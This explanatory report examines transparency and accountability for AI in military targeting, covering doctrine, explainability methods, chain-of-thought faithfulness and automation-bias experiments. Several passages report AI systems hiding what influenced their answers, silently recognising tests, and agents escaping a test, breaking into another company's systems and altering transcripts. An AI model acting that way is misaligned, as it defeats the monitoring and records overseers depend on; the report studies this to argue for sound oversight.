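# Transparency and public accountability for AI in military decision-making

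## What does it mean for military AI to be transparent and accountable?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for recruitment, logistics, equipment maintenance, surveillance and, increasingly, for choosing what to attack. Many governments have promised that these systems will be transparent and that people will stay accountable for them. Transparency can mean a technical explanation of how a system's inputs and internal workings led to a given output. It can also mean public transparency, which is openness to citizens and their representatives about which systems the armed forces use, for what, under what rules and with what results. A military can have one kind without the other, since its engineers may be able to explain every output of a program that the public has never heard of, and a government may publish detailed rules for a program whose workings nobody understands.

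On 28 February 2026, US forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 157 people. Four and a half months later, the US Department of Defense had still issued no official statement, as Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) noted in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*. People ask different questions about such a strike, and different people can answer them. Knowing how a strike comes about helps show who could answer which question.

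### From intelligence to an approved strike

In military usage, targeting means selecting targets, ranking them and matching a response to each. The US doctrine document *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) divides targeting into six phases, which can overlap and repeat.

The commander first sets objectives, priorities and limits. In the second phase, analysts study the adversary as a set of systems, such as air defences or fuel supply, and look for the parts whose loss would matter most. Each possible target gets an electronic folder of intelligence, planning and legal information, and is later added to a list of candidates. In an optional step called vetting, intelligence agencies review targets that the commander sees as having a high risk of being misidentified or having a dual use. In validation, a board or similar body checks that each candidate fits the commander's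 guidance and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when and how troops may use force. Targets that pass go onto a joint target list, or onto a restricted list if conditions apply. A separate no-strike list holds protected places such as hospitals and schools. Staff then compile the nominated targets into a prioritised list for a set period, and the commander approves it.

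In the third phase, planners match weapons to targets and estimate the collateral damage. In the fourth, the commander decides and forces are assigned. In the fifth, the mission is planned and carried out, and in the sixth, the result is assessed. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander and staff on the law throughout. When a target turns up unexpectedly, usually within the current 24 hours of operations, the staff follow the same steps more quickly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold them to the same general standards but accept that they may know less about the target.

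A decision-support system is software that gathers or ranks information, or recommends actions, while a person formally decides. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several published doctrines into four phases of targeting: setting goals, identifying targets, execution and assessment. They find current or near-term uses for the software in the last three. During identification, it can list possible targets, for instance by picking out people whose daily movements resemble those of existing suspects. During execution, it can follow a target. The Israeli system "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person is at a given place. After an attack, software can help estimate the damage. They consider its use in setting a campaign's goals still mostly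 an aspiration.

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists what such a system does: it takes in many kinds of data, gives users information suited to their roles, lets them build their own displays, automates some of the steps in carrying out a decision, gives everyone a common picture and connects to existing military software. The paper reports that in 2022, 20 soldiers of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. By early 2026 every US combatant command, the top level of operational headquarters, had licences for it. The comparison of staff numbers does not show whether the targets were chosen better or worse, but it suggests that fewer people now look at each target and could later explain why it was on the list.

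### Where autonomous weapons differ

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross says in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armed forces already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The committee also warns of a trend towards loosening those limits.

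According to Blanchard and Bruun, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ mainly in how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person acts on the output. That person is a safeguard, though a weaker one where there is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In practice, one system can fall into both categories. The US Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself.

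Diplomats and scholars have argued about autonomous weapons for years, but decision-support systems have had comparatively little attention, as Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. One reason may be that people find it reassuring when a human makes the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". This may well be true, but it leaves open what information those humans see. Software that ranks targets influences which ones its users see and concentrate on, so a commander who makes every final decision can still be choosing from a list that the software shaped.

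### Explaining a system, and to whom

*Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) distinguishes several terms that people often use interchangeably in debates on military AI. Interpretability requires that the people who operate a system understand how the model works and the reasoning behind particular outputs. Explainability is the degree to which anyone can give an understandable account of how the system arrives at its results, without reproducing every calculation. Deep neural networks, the models behind much of current AI, are hard to explain because they pass data through so many layers of calculation that people cannot follow how a given output came about. Engineers call them black boxes for this reason. Methods for explaining them exist, but mostly yield approximations.

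Traceability is a weaker requirement than explainability. It means keeping records that let someone reconstruct which data, software version and people were involved in a decision. An Israeli colonel quoted by Marijan used the word more loosely when he said he was sometimes "satisfied with traceability, not explainability". He wanted to understand and monitor the critical parts of the process without knowing what every "neuron" was doing. A military can keep good records even when the model is a black box. The records could show that an analyst approved a building as a target on a certain morning, using images from a certain date, without explaining why the model had scored the building highly.

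In a 2024 article that Marijan discusses, Nathan Gabriel Wood argues that a commander needs to know when a system will work and when it will not. He thinks explainability is more useful to designers and troubleshooters, and that it may do harm if it makes users believe an explainable system is unlikely to err. Marijan replies that accountability after the event still requires some explainability. Otherwise an investigator cannot establish whether the system malfunctioned or a person made the decision that led to a possible war crime. The two positions can be reconciled, since Wood is writing about the use of a system and Marijan about the inquiry afterwards.

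Transparency also depends on who receives the information. Internal transparency covers what a military's own operators, commanders, lawyers and auditors can know about a system, while external transparency covers what people outside the military can know, including other states and the public. Marijan finds that governments tend to understand transparency in the internal sense. Her main example is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It asks states to develop military AI with methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that are transparent to "their relevant defense personnel", so a state could fully comply without telling its parliament anything.

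Some of the reluctance is justified, because details of how a system works could help an enemy corrupt its data or interfere with it. Marijan therefore does not expect outside bodies to audit these systems in the near term. She looks instead to states to exchange information about their policies and, to some degree, the technology itself, alongside binding law.

### How transparency acquired a technical meaning

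Aula and Erkkilä (2024), in *AI and transparency*, trace the idea of open government to the Enlightenment, when writers began to describe a form of rule that citizens can and should scrutinise. Sweden passed a law in 1766 that gave people the right to publish information about the state and its documents, but it long remained an exception among secretive bureaucracies. Government transparency spread from the middle of the twentieth century, and after the Cold War it also took on an economic sense tied to open markets. In the 1980s, software developers first linked openness to computing by arguing that programmers should share their source code with the public. Over roughly the past decade, a specialist literature has applied transparency to algorithms, extending it to include whether a person can interpret a model or inspect its training data.

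Aula and Erkkilä argue that a shift in vocabulary matters because whoever defines a problem also narrows the range of solutions, and each solution suits some interests better than others. If the problem is defined as an opaque model, the solution is a better tool for explaining models, which developers can supply. People then stop asking who may challenge the organisation that uses the system. Aula and Erkkilä draw on Jenna Burrell's distinction between opacity that comes from an organisation's secrecy, from people's lack of technical skill, and from the machine-learning model itself. Explanation tools address the model and may help unskilled readers a little, but they do nothing about secrecy, which is likely to be the largest obstacle for outsiders when armed forces use AI.

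Aula and Erkkilä add that selective openness can give people a false sense of security, and that most citizens lack the knowledge or resources to challenge an algorithm's results even when they can see them. They conclude that technical work on transparency often makes individual problems visible "without providing a tangible mechanism of accountability". Their paper traces the history of a concept and reviews mostly civilian literature. It does not measure whether governments that invest in explainable models become less open in other ways, and some of its examples suggest they do not. France expects public bodies to publish descriptions of the algorithms they use in decisions, and Britain has a standard format for these descriptions.

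However, research on AI in city services supports their complaint. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) judge that most work on explaining AI is hard for lay people to understand, covers only the inside of the model and gives those affected no way to change anything. They borrow the public administration scholar David Heald's distinction between effective transparency and nominal transparency, in which recipients cannot understand or use the information they are given.

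### What accountability adds

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) criticises the use of "accountability" as a label for almost anything good about government, and proposes a narrow definition. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation, such as a pilot, an air force or a defence minister. The forum is whoever has the standing to hear the account, such as a court, a parliamentary committee or an audit office. The actor must inform the forum about what they did, and explain and justify it. The forum can question the actor about the facts and the legitimacy of the conduct, and then pass judgement. The actor may face consequences, which range from prison or disciplinary measures to resignation or a ruined reputation. Bovens doesn't require that consequences follow in every case, but he considers an actor who can't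 face any to be only providing information.

Transparency by itself does not meet this definition, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. A defence ministry that publishes its principles for AI is being transparent about them. It becomes accountable once a committee can summon the minister, ask which operations departed from the principles, and impose consequences for an unsatisfactory answer. A technical explanation can give the committee evidence, but the software cannot answer to the committee in the minister's place. The law of war also places responsibility on people. The ICRC stated in a 2025 submission to the United Nations that the humans who use a system have the duty to comply with the law and remain accountable for their judgements about whether an attack is lawful.

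AI can weaken accountability even where officials are honest. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, imagine a personnel officer who ranks job applicants with software that is unsuited to the post. She does not know this because she was poorly trained, and her managers give her little time and strongly encourage her to use the tool. She can state her reasons truthfully, but they are bad reasons, and the managers owe the applicant no explanation. An intelligence analyst with a long list of recommended targets and a few minutes for each might be in a similar position. Loi and Spielkamp also point out that the public can hold institutions accountable through auditors, who inspect what the public cannot see. Auditing therefore matters a good deal for institutions with real secrets.

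Three kinds of accountability are relevant to a military strike:

- Legal accountability runs to courts, which measure conduct against detailed rules. Bovens considers it the least ambiguous kind.
- Military-disciplinary accountability runs up the chain of command. Bovens has no separate military category, but what he terms hierarchical accountability comes close: superiors question their subordinates, while the highest official answers to the outside world.
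- Political accountability retraces the path by which voters hand power to representatives, and representatives to ministers. Ministers answer to the legislature and, at elections, representatives answer to the voters.

One kind of accountability can work while another fails. A strike may be legal and still follow from a policy that voters would reject. A commander may discipline an analyst for skipping a check, while the officials who cut the number of checkers never have to explain themselves. Bovens calls the underlying difficulty the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider struggles to tell who should answer for it. Targeting is a clear case because it involves analysts, validation boards, lawyers, planners and commanders, and software adds its designers and suppliers. Holding the minister responsible for everything is simple but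 can be unfair. Judging each person by their own contribution is fairer but requires records of who did what.

The table lists people who might ask about a strike in which software played a part, and the kind of answer each would need.

| Who asks | What they need to know | Technical explanation or political account? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to rely on this output now, and when the system tends to fail | Technical explanation, if it is quick to grasp, along with training and test results |
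| Commander | Whether the target is lawful and worth attacking, and how reliable the recommendation is | Technical explanation in part; the legal and military judgement is the commander's own |
| Investigator | Which data, software and people contributed, and whether a fault or a human decision caused the harm | Technical explanation, together with traceable records and testimony |
| Legislator | Which systems are in use, who authorised them, under what rules and with what results | Political account, with technical findings as evidence |
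| Citizen | What the armed forces do in the public's name, and who answers for it | Political account |
| Victim | Why the attack happened, who is responsible and what redress will follow | Political account, and often a legal one; a technical explanation covers only part of the "why" |

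## What can a technical explanation of a military AI system show?

Technical explanations can be useful to operators, commanders and investigators, but the methods for producing them measure different things. Some involve rerunning the model with altered inputs, while others involve fitting a simpler model to its outputs or trying to interpret its internal activity. A language model can also write out reasons for its own answers.

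*AI Enabling Technologies* (2019), a survey of AI for US defence and intelligence, notes that early expert systems, which applied rules written by people, were often explainable by design. Neural networks learn their settings from data, and the survey rates the explainability of most off-the-shelf models as poor. By 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, had begun a programme on explainable AI (XAI). Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, credits military researchers with leading the early work on XAI and DARPA's projects with much of its later visibility. Researchers in the field wanted to make models explainable without making them less accurate, and to help users trust them to the right degree. The 2019 survey warned that an explanation can make sense to a person without fully describing how the system reached its recommendation.

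*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (2019) lists six kinds of recipient for explanations, including the people affected by a decision and examiners such as auditors. It proposes explanations made up of layers. One layer would tie the explanation to the model's internal states, so that it was more than a rationalisation after the fact, and the next would justify the output in terms a user could follow. Many methods in use today provide something like the second layer, with only a weak link to the first.

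### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to an output. For an image, the result is usually a heatmap, which colours the areas that mattered most. A simple way to make one is to cover a patch of the image, run the model again, record how far its score falls, and repeat for every patch. Other methods use the network's equations to calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the score.

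Shapley values come from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its players. When applied to a model, the method adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much each one changes the score, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

A hypothetical model scores how likely a building is to be a military target. It uses two inputs, a database label reading "military" and the building's nearness to a base. The score is 0.10 with neither input, 0.60 with the label alone, 0.30 with nearness alone, and 0.90 with both. The inputs can arrive in either order.

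| Order of arrival | Change due to the label | Change due to nearness |
|---|---|---|
| Label, then nearness | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Nearness, then label | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The two shares add up to 0.80, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90. An analyst can see that the label contributed more than twice as much as the location.

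This explanation is correct about the model, but it doesn't show whether the label is true, who should have updated it or who chose to rely on it. If the building had become a school years earlier and nobody had changed the record, every number in the table would be the same. An out-of-date record reportedly played a part in the strike on the school in Minab. Shapley values would still help an inquiry by showing that the label is the input to check first. To find out why the label was wrong, the inquiry would have to examine how people maintained the database.

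Even as a description of the model, the two shares are incomplete. The label alone adds 0.50 and nearness alone adds 0.20, but together they add 0.80, and the method splits the extra 0.10 equally between them. Another model could score 0.65 on the label alone and 0.35 on nearness alone and have the same Shapley values, although it would give an unlabelled building near a base 0.35 instead of 0.20. The shares also depend on how analysts define "no inputs". Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so analysts substitute typical values, and a different idea of a typical building gives different shares. Ten inputs can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, so software usually estimates the average from a sample of them.

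Another weakness of heatmaps is that they show which parts of a picture affected a model's score, but not what the model detected there. Wood recounts an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which one heatmap marked the parts of a dog's photograph that a model had used as evidence for "Siberian husky", and another marked the evidence in the same photograph for "transverse flute". The two heatmaps looked very similar. An operator who saw only the husky heatmap might reasonably have taken it as a sign that the model had recognized what was in the photograph.

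Some explanations may reflect nothing that the model has learned. In 2009 neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. Using common statistical methods, they found areas that seemed to respond. They had made many comparisons without correcting for the number, so some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on explaining AI has a similar problem. Feature attribution and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. The paper proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against alternatives. An armed force could do a basic test by running its heatmap software on an untrained copy of the network. If those heatmaps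 looked just as convincing, the originals would be poor evidence of how the trained model works.

### Simpler models and altered inputs

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model that approximates a black box. Engineers run many cases through the original model, record its outputs and train the surrogate to reproduce them. Marijan's examples are a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and a short decision tree, which reaches an output through a few yes-or-no questions. The engineers can then check how often the surrogate's outputs match the original's.

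Suppose that a decision tree, used as a surrogate for a targeting model, agrees with it on 95% of 10,000 buildings. The tree would give a commander a fair idea of the kinds of building the model tends to flag. But it would be wrong about the model's output for 500 buildings, and a disputed target could easily be one of them, because simple rules tend to fail on unusual cases. Engineers can instead fit a surrogate only to cases that resemble the disputed one. It is then usually more accurate for those cases, but it can't be used to describe the model in general. Marijan notes that some scholars call the understanding that people gain from much of this research "ersatz".

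A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. Software typically searches for the smallest such change by altering the inputs and rerunning the model. Suppose the invented system above lists every building that scores at least 0.70, including the one that scored 0.90. That building would have scored 0.30 without the label and 0.60 without its nearness to the base, so either change would have kept it off the list. Both explanations are true, but the first draws attention to the database and the second to the map, so whoever chooses which one to present can influence what investigators examine.

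Investigators could use a counterfactual to test whether the wrong label put the building on the list, by correcting the label and rerunning the model. If the building dropped off, they would know that the model would not have listed it without the error. The attack might still have happened, though, because an analyst might have nominated the building for other reasons.

These methods may also work less well in the field than in the laboratory. In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) draw on experience in the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre. They report that explainability in object detection, including target recognition, depends heavily on the model's design, its training data and where people use it, and often gets worse when the data change. An air force that has checked its heatmaps on images of one region therefore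 needs to check them again when it uses the system in another.

Lindelauf and Meerveld also write that companies with the resources to build advanced systems either do not make them explainable or keep their methods secret to protect a competitive advantage. They suggest contracts that would let trusted government partners audit a system while keeping it closed to the rest of the market. This would improve internal transparency but give the public no more information about the system.

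### A language model's stated reasoning

If a decision-support system includes a language model, users can ask the model for reasons. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is itself model output, although it is easy to read and looks like a person's working. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer.

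In a common test of faithfulness, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours one answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran this test with six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, compared with 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so the detail in an explanation was not evidence that it was complete.

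*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. In the 10,276 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the models' rates of acknowledging it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that invited the models to agree with someone's opinion. Armed forces have reason to worry about this, because a system could lean towards what a commander seems to believe while citing only the imagery.

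Using a keyword count, Young also estimated that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. A user who saw only the answer would usually not know that the hint had influenced it, so a military that wants to investigate errors later should save the chain of thought as well.

The exact percentages are uncertain, because the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points when Young classified the same cases in three different ways. The models were also answering exam questions, so the rates may be different for intelligence reports. Still, even the best of the 12 models left out the hint in about one case in ten. Other research that Young cites suggests that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring without being fully faithful, provided that it often reveals the behaviour that monitors care about. An investigator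 who finds a reference to an old label in the model's reasoning has a good lead, but can't rule out that the model relied on the label just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

Newer models may be harder to monitor in this way. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more of their work internally, the written record will cover less of it.

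### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability research tries to avoid this problem by examining what happens inside the network. A running language model represents its current state as long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic for turning these numbers into text. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe a list in words and another to rebuild the list from the description alone. If the rebuilt list is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the same information. However, the training rewards only accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret.

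Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised a test without saying so in its output, and other methods supported this result. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the rate of this unspoken recognition was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In ordinary use, with no test to recognise, the method still gave a positive reading about 4% of the time. A rate just above 5% is therefore hard to distinguish from noise, and a single positive reading would be weak evidence about a single decision. The audit still gives armed forces a reason to be cautious about testing, because a language model that recognises a test may behave differently in operations.

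Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to understand neural networks completely by breaking them down into parts that people can interpret. Lindsey, who announced a change of priorities on 3 December 2026, says this has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months, including investigations into why models have misbehaved. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translating activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year before Lindsey's announcement, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained.

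Both companies have full access to their own models and employ leading specialists in the field. If they cannot fully explain a large model, a defence ministry that buys one probably cannot either. The ministry may still be able to answer a narrower question, such as whether the model responded to a particular feature of an image.

### What logs record

Traceability depends on logs, which are evidence of what happened. A useful log for a decision-support system would record the input data, the model version, the model's score, what appeared on the user's screen and what the user did next. If a log showed that an analyst approved a target nine seconds after it appeared, an inquiry would learn something about the quality of the human check that it could not learn from Shapley values or a heatmap.

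Investigators also need logs to use most of the other methods. They can calculate Shapley values or test a counterfactual after a strike only if someone has kept the inputs and the exact version of the model. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) points out that developers may retrain a model within months or even weeks, sometimes before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. If a system can rewrite its own program during operation, investigators may be unable to establish afterwards which code was running. Armed forces would have to archive each version they use, and supplier contracts would have to allow it.

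The British defence ministry partly relies on records of this kind. According to *The UK's AI Principles*, some machine-learning systems are difficult to explain fully, so the ministry must be able to audit either the systems or their outputs. The audit has to satisfy the people formally responsible, which makes it a form of internal transparency. An audit of outputs can reveal a high error rate even if nobody knows the cause.

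Logs can be incomplete, and people or software can alter them. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how AI agents escaped a test at OpenAI in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems. Investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of those they evaluated. Military records need to be stored where neither the system nor the people whose conduct they document can change them.

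### What operators need

Wood doubts that better explanations would help the people who use these systems in combat very much. He begins with weapons that contain no AI, such as the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The soldiers who launch it need to know in which conditions it will hit the wrong target, and training can teach them this without making them engineers.

He then considers weapons that do contain opaque AI. If such a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation. Explanations prepared in advance would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light in which the weapon might encounter an object, so they would be either too long to use or too selective to rely on. A person supervising the weapon has little time to read an explanation. A short one may leave out the factor causing an error, and a full one may require technical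 knowledge that soldiers lack.

Wood also worries that when a system provides explanations, commanders might treat explainability as a box to tick, or assume that someone trained on one system can safely switch to another. He would prefer dedicated "handlers" who train with a particular system for a long time, as soldiers do with combat dogs. He illustrates this with his own dog, Buddy, who has at least six kinds of sniffing. One is faster and more frantic and means that food is nearby, but a stranger can't use this explanation without knowing how Buddy normally sniffs.

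In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Wood thinks today's methods could probably have made the ship's combat system explainable. He blames the disaster on failures in how the crew worked with the system and how units communicated, and argues that better communication would have prevented it, but the account he quotes also mentions a poor interface between the crew and the machine. Marijan reports that the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, distinguish explainability from "display transparency", which lets users see in real time what a system is doing. The Vincennes case supports Wood's view that the crew did not need a theory of the software, but it also suggests that operators badly need some kinds of transparency.

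The handler model works best when conditions stay familiar. Marijan gives the example of a reconnaissance system that performs well in Ukraine and is then sent to a desert, and she cites experts who want armed forces to recertify a system before using it outside the conditions in which they tested it. The model also depends on feedback. A dog handler usually sees quickly when the dog has made a mistake, but an analyst who approves a building from a ranked list may never learn what was inside. Years of using the list could make the analyst more confident without improving their judgement.

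Wood has since qualified his position. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) he still argues that trust does not require transparency, since people trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. He also argues that an explanation helps only people who already trust it, and that a misleading explanation can damage trust more than giving none. But he concedes that familiarity does not automatically enable people to predict behavior. Pet owners, for example, are not always the best at predicting what their animals will do. He says prediction also takes some technical knowledge.

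In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Arthur Holland Michel prefers the word "understandability". As Marijan summarises it, the term covers both a system's technical qualities and the user's capacity to understand it, and it avoids suggesting that the machine is an agent giving reasons. An explanation that satisfies an engineer can therefore fail for a tired operator who has only thirty seconds, so a military has to test understandability with the people who will use the system. Developers seldom run such tests, judging by the title of *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025).

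Holland Michel also separates two senses of predictability. In the technical sense, a system is predictable if it performs as it did in testing or in line with its training data. In the operational sense, it is predictable if people can anticipate what it will do on a mission. He imagines a drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone may be very reliable, but its operators cannot know exactly what it will do because they do not know what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, and that the useful test is whether people can predict what the drone will do if it meets a particular obstacle.

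Both writers want operators to be able to anticipate a system's behaviour without advanced technical expertise. Holland Michel also wants military systems to be highly understandable as well as highly predictable. It is not clear how understandable or predictable they would need to be. According to UNIDIR's announcement of the study, *Mystery Machines*, there was too little clarity about how to measure or enforce suitable thresholds.

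What a technical explanation can show probably depends on the task. *Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025) compares underwater vehicles with satellites. A mine-hunting vehicle works with noisy sonar data and may have to react at once, so its operators need confidence levels and explanations in real time. A satellite usually has hours or days to avoid a collision, which leaves time for detailed audits before and after a manoeuvre. Targeting staff may face both situations in the same week, when they build a target list over several days and then have to deal with an unexpected target.

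### What investigators need

Marijan wants some explainability to support inquiries after the event. She adds that people who work closely with a system must understand some of what lies behind it, such as the basis for its reported accuracy. She also wants armed forces to review, after every update, how the system behaves and how responsibility is assigned. An explanation of the current version may be little help to someone investigating a strike that used an earlier one.

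In *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), an article for the Lieber Institute at West Point, William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, questions whether a military can rely on test results instead. A system may reach the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. For example, if the invented model relied mostly on the database label, it would do very well in a test area where every label was up to date, but badly in an area with old records. The test results would not reveal this weakness, but Shapley values calculated during testing could have shown how much the model depended on the label.

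Boothby considers the objection that people make mistakes too. He answers that others can usually identify and understand a human error and learn from it. With AI it may be impossible to find out what went wrong, or to do so in time, which delays both learning from the error and assigning responsibility for it. He slightly overstates the difference, because people also misremember their reasons and sometimes lie about them. But an investigator can question an analyst again, compare the answers with other testimony and ask what the analyst knew at the time. The hint experiments show that a language model's answers are a poor substitute for an analyst's.

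*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) also finds that a lack of explainability makes failures harder to diagnose. Small changes to a complex model's input can produce very different outputs, and engineers cannot test every condition in advance. Diagnosis is even harder when several systems feed into one another. One model might identify a vehicle, a second link it to a suspect and a third rank it as a target. Boothby asks whether anyone could explain the final result of such a chain, even if they could explain each part.

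*'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons, proposes making explanation a legal condition of using autonomous weapons. The group argues that this rule would prohibit some kinds of system altogether and make it easier to judge the use of the rest. Boothby doubts that states would hold back. He expects a country fighting for its survival to pursue any technology that seems to offer a significant advantage, whether or not anyone can explain how it works.

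## Do explanations help people judge what a system recommends?

Wood's doubts about explanations rest partly on a claim about how people behave, which experiments can test. In a typical experiment, researchers give people a task and AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and record when people follow the advice. Accepting wrong advice is a sign of automation bias. People may also reject good advice despite evidence that the software is reliable, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. A useful explanation would reduce both kinds of error by helping people tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

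### Experiments on identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest experiment in a security setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, judged whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person saw ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as extensively tested or as still in testing.

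People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the middle group to overconfident beginners, who know enough to trust a technology but not enough to recognise its limits.

However, switching is not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. Participants also found the task hard, correctly identifying an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely more than they would have by guessing. A person who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who follows AI advice than of who is misled by it.

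In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. These percentages are low partly because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, practice scores and background in AI.

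The cadets seemed no better than the public at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues count 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's as rejections of correct advice, but these figures are hard to interpret. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, about the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice, so it probably includes many cases where a cadet's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to change.

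The description of the adviser affected the cadets more than the public. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as "extensively" tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public's rates were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. Relying on the description would be sensible with a real system, but in the experiment it had no connection with whether the advice was right. Cadets who relied on it were responding to an assurance they could not check, and they might respond the same way to an unjustified assurance from a supplier.

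The study can't show that military training caused the difference between the groups, because the cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit and the public had taken the survey three years earlier. Cadets are also students, so experienced analysts might do better or worse. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions, but such trust doesn't show whether an officer would catch an error. Nobody in the aircraft experiments was told why the adviser had chosen an answer, so the evidence on explanations comes mostly from civilian tasks.

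### Advice with and without an explanation

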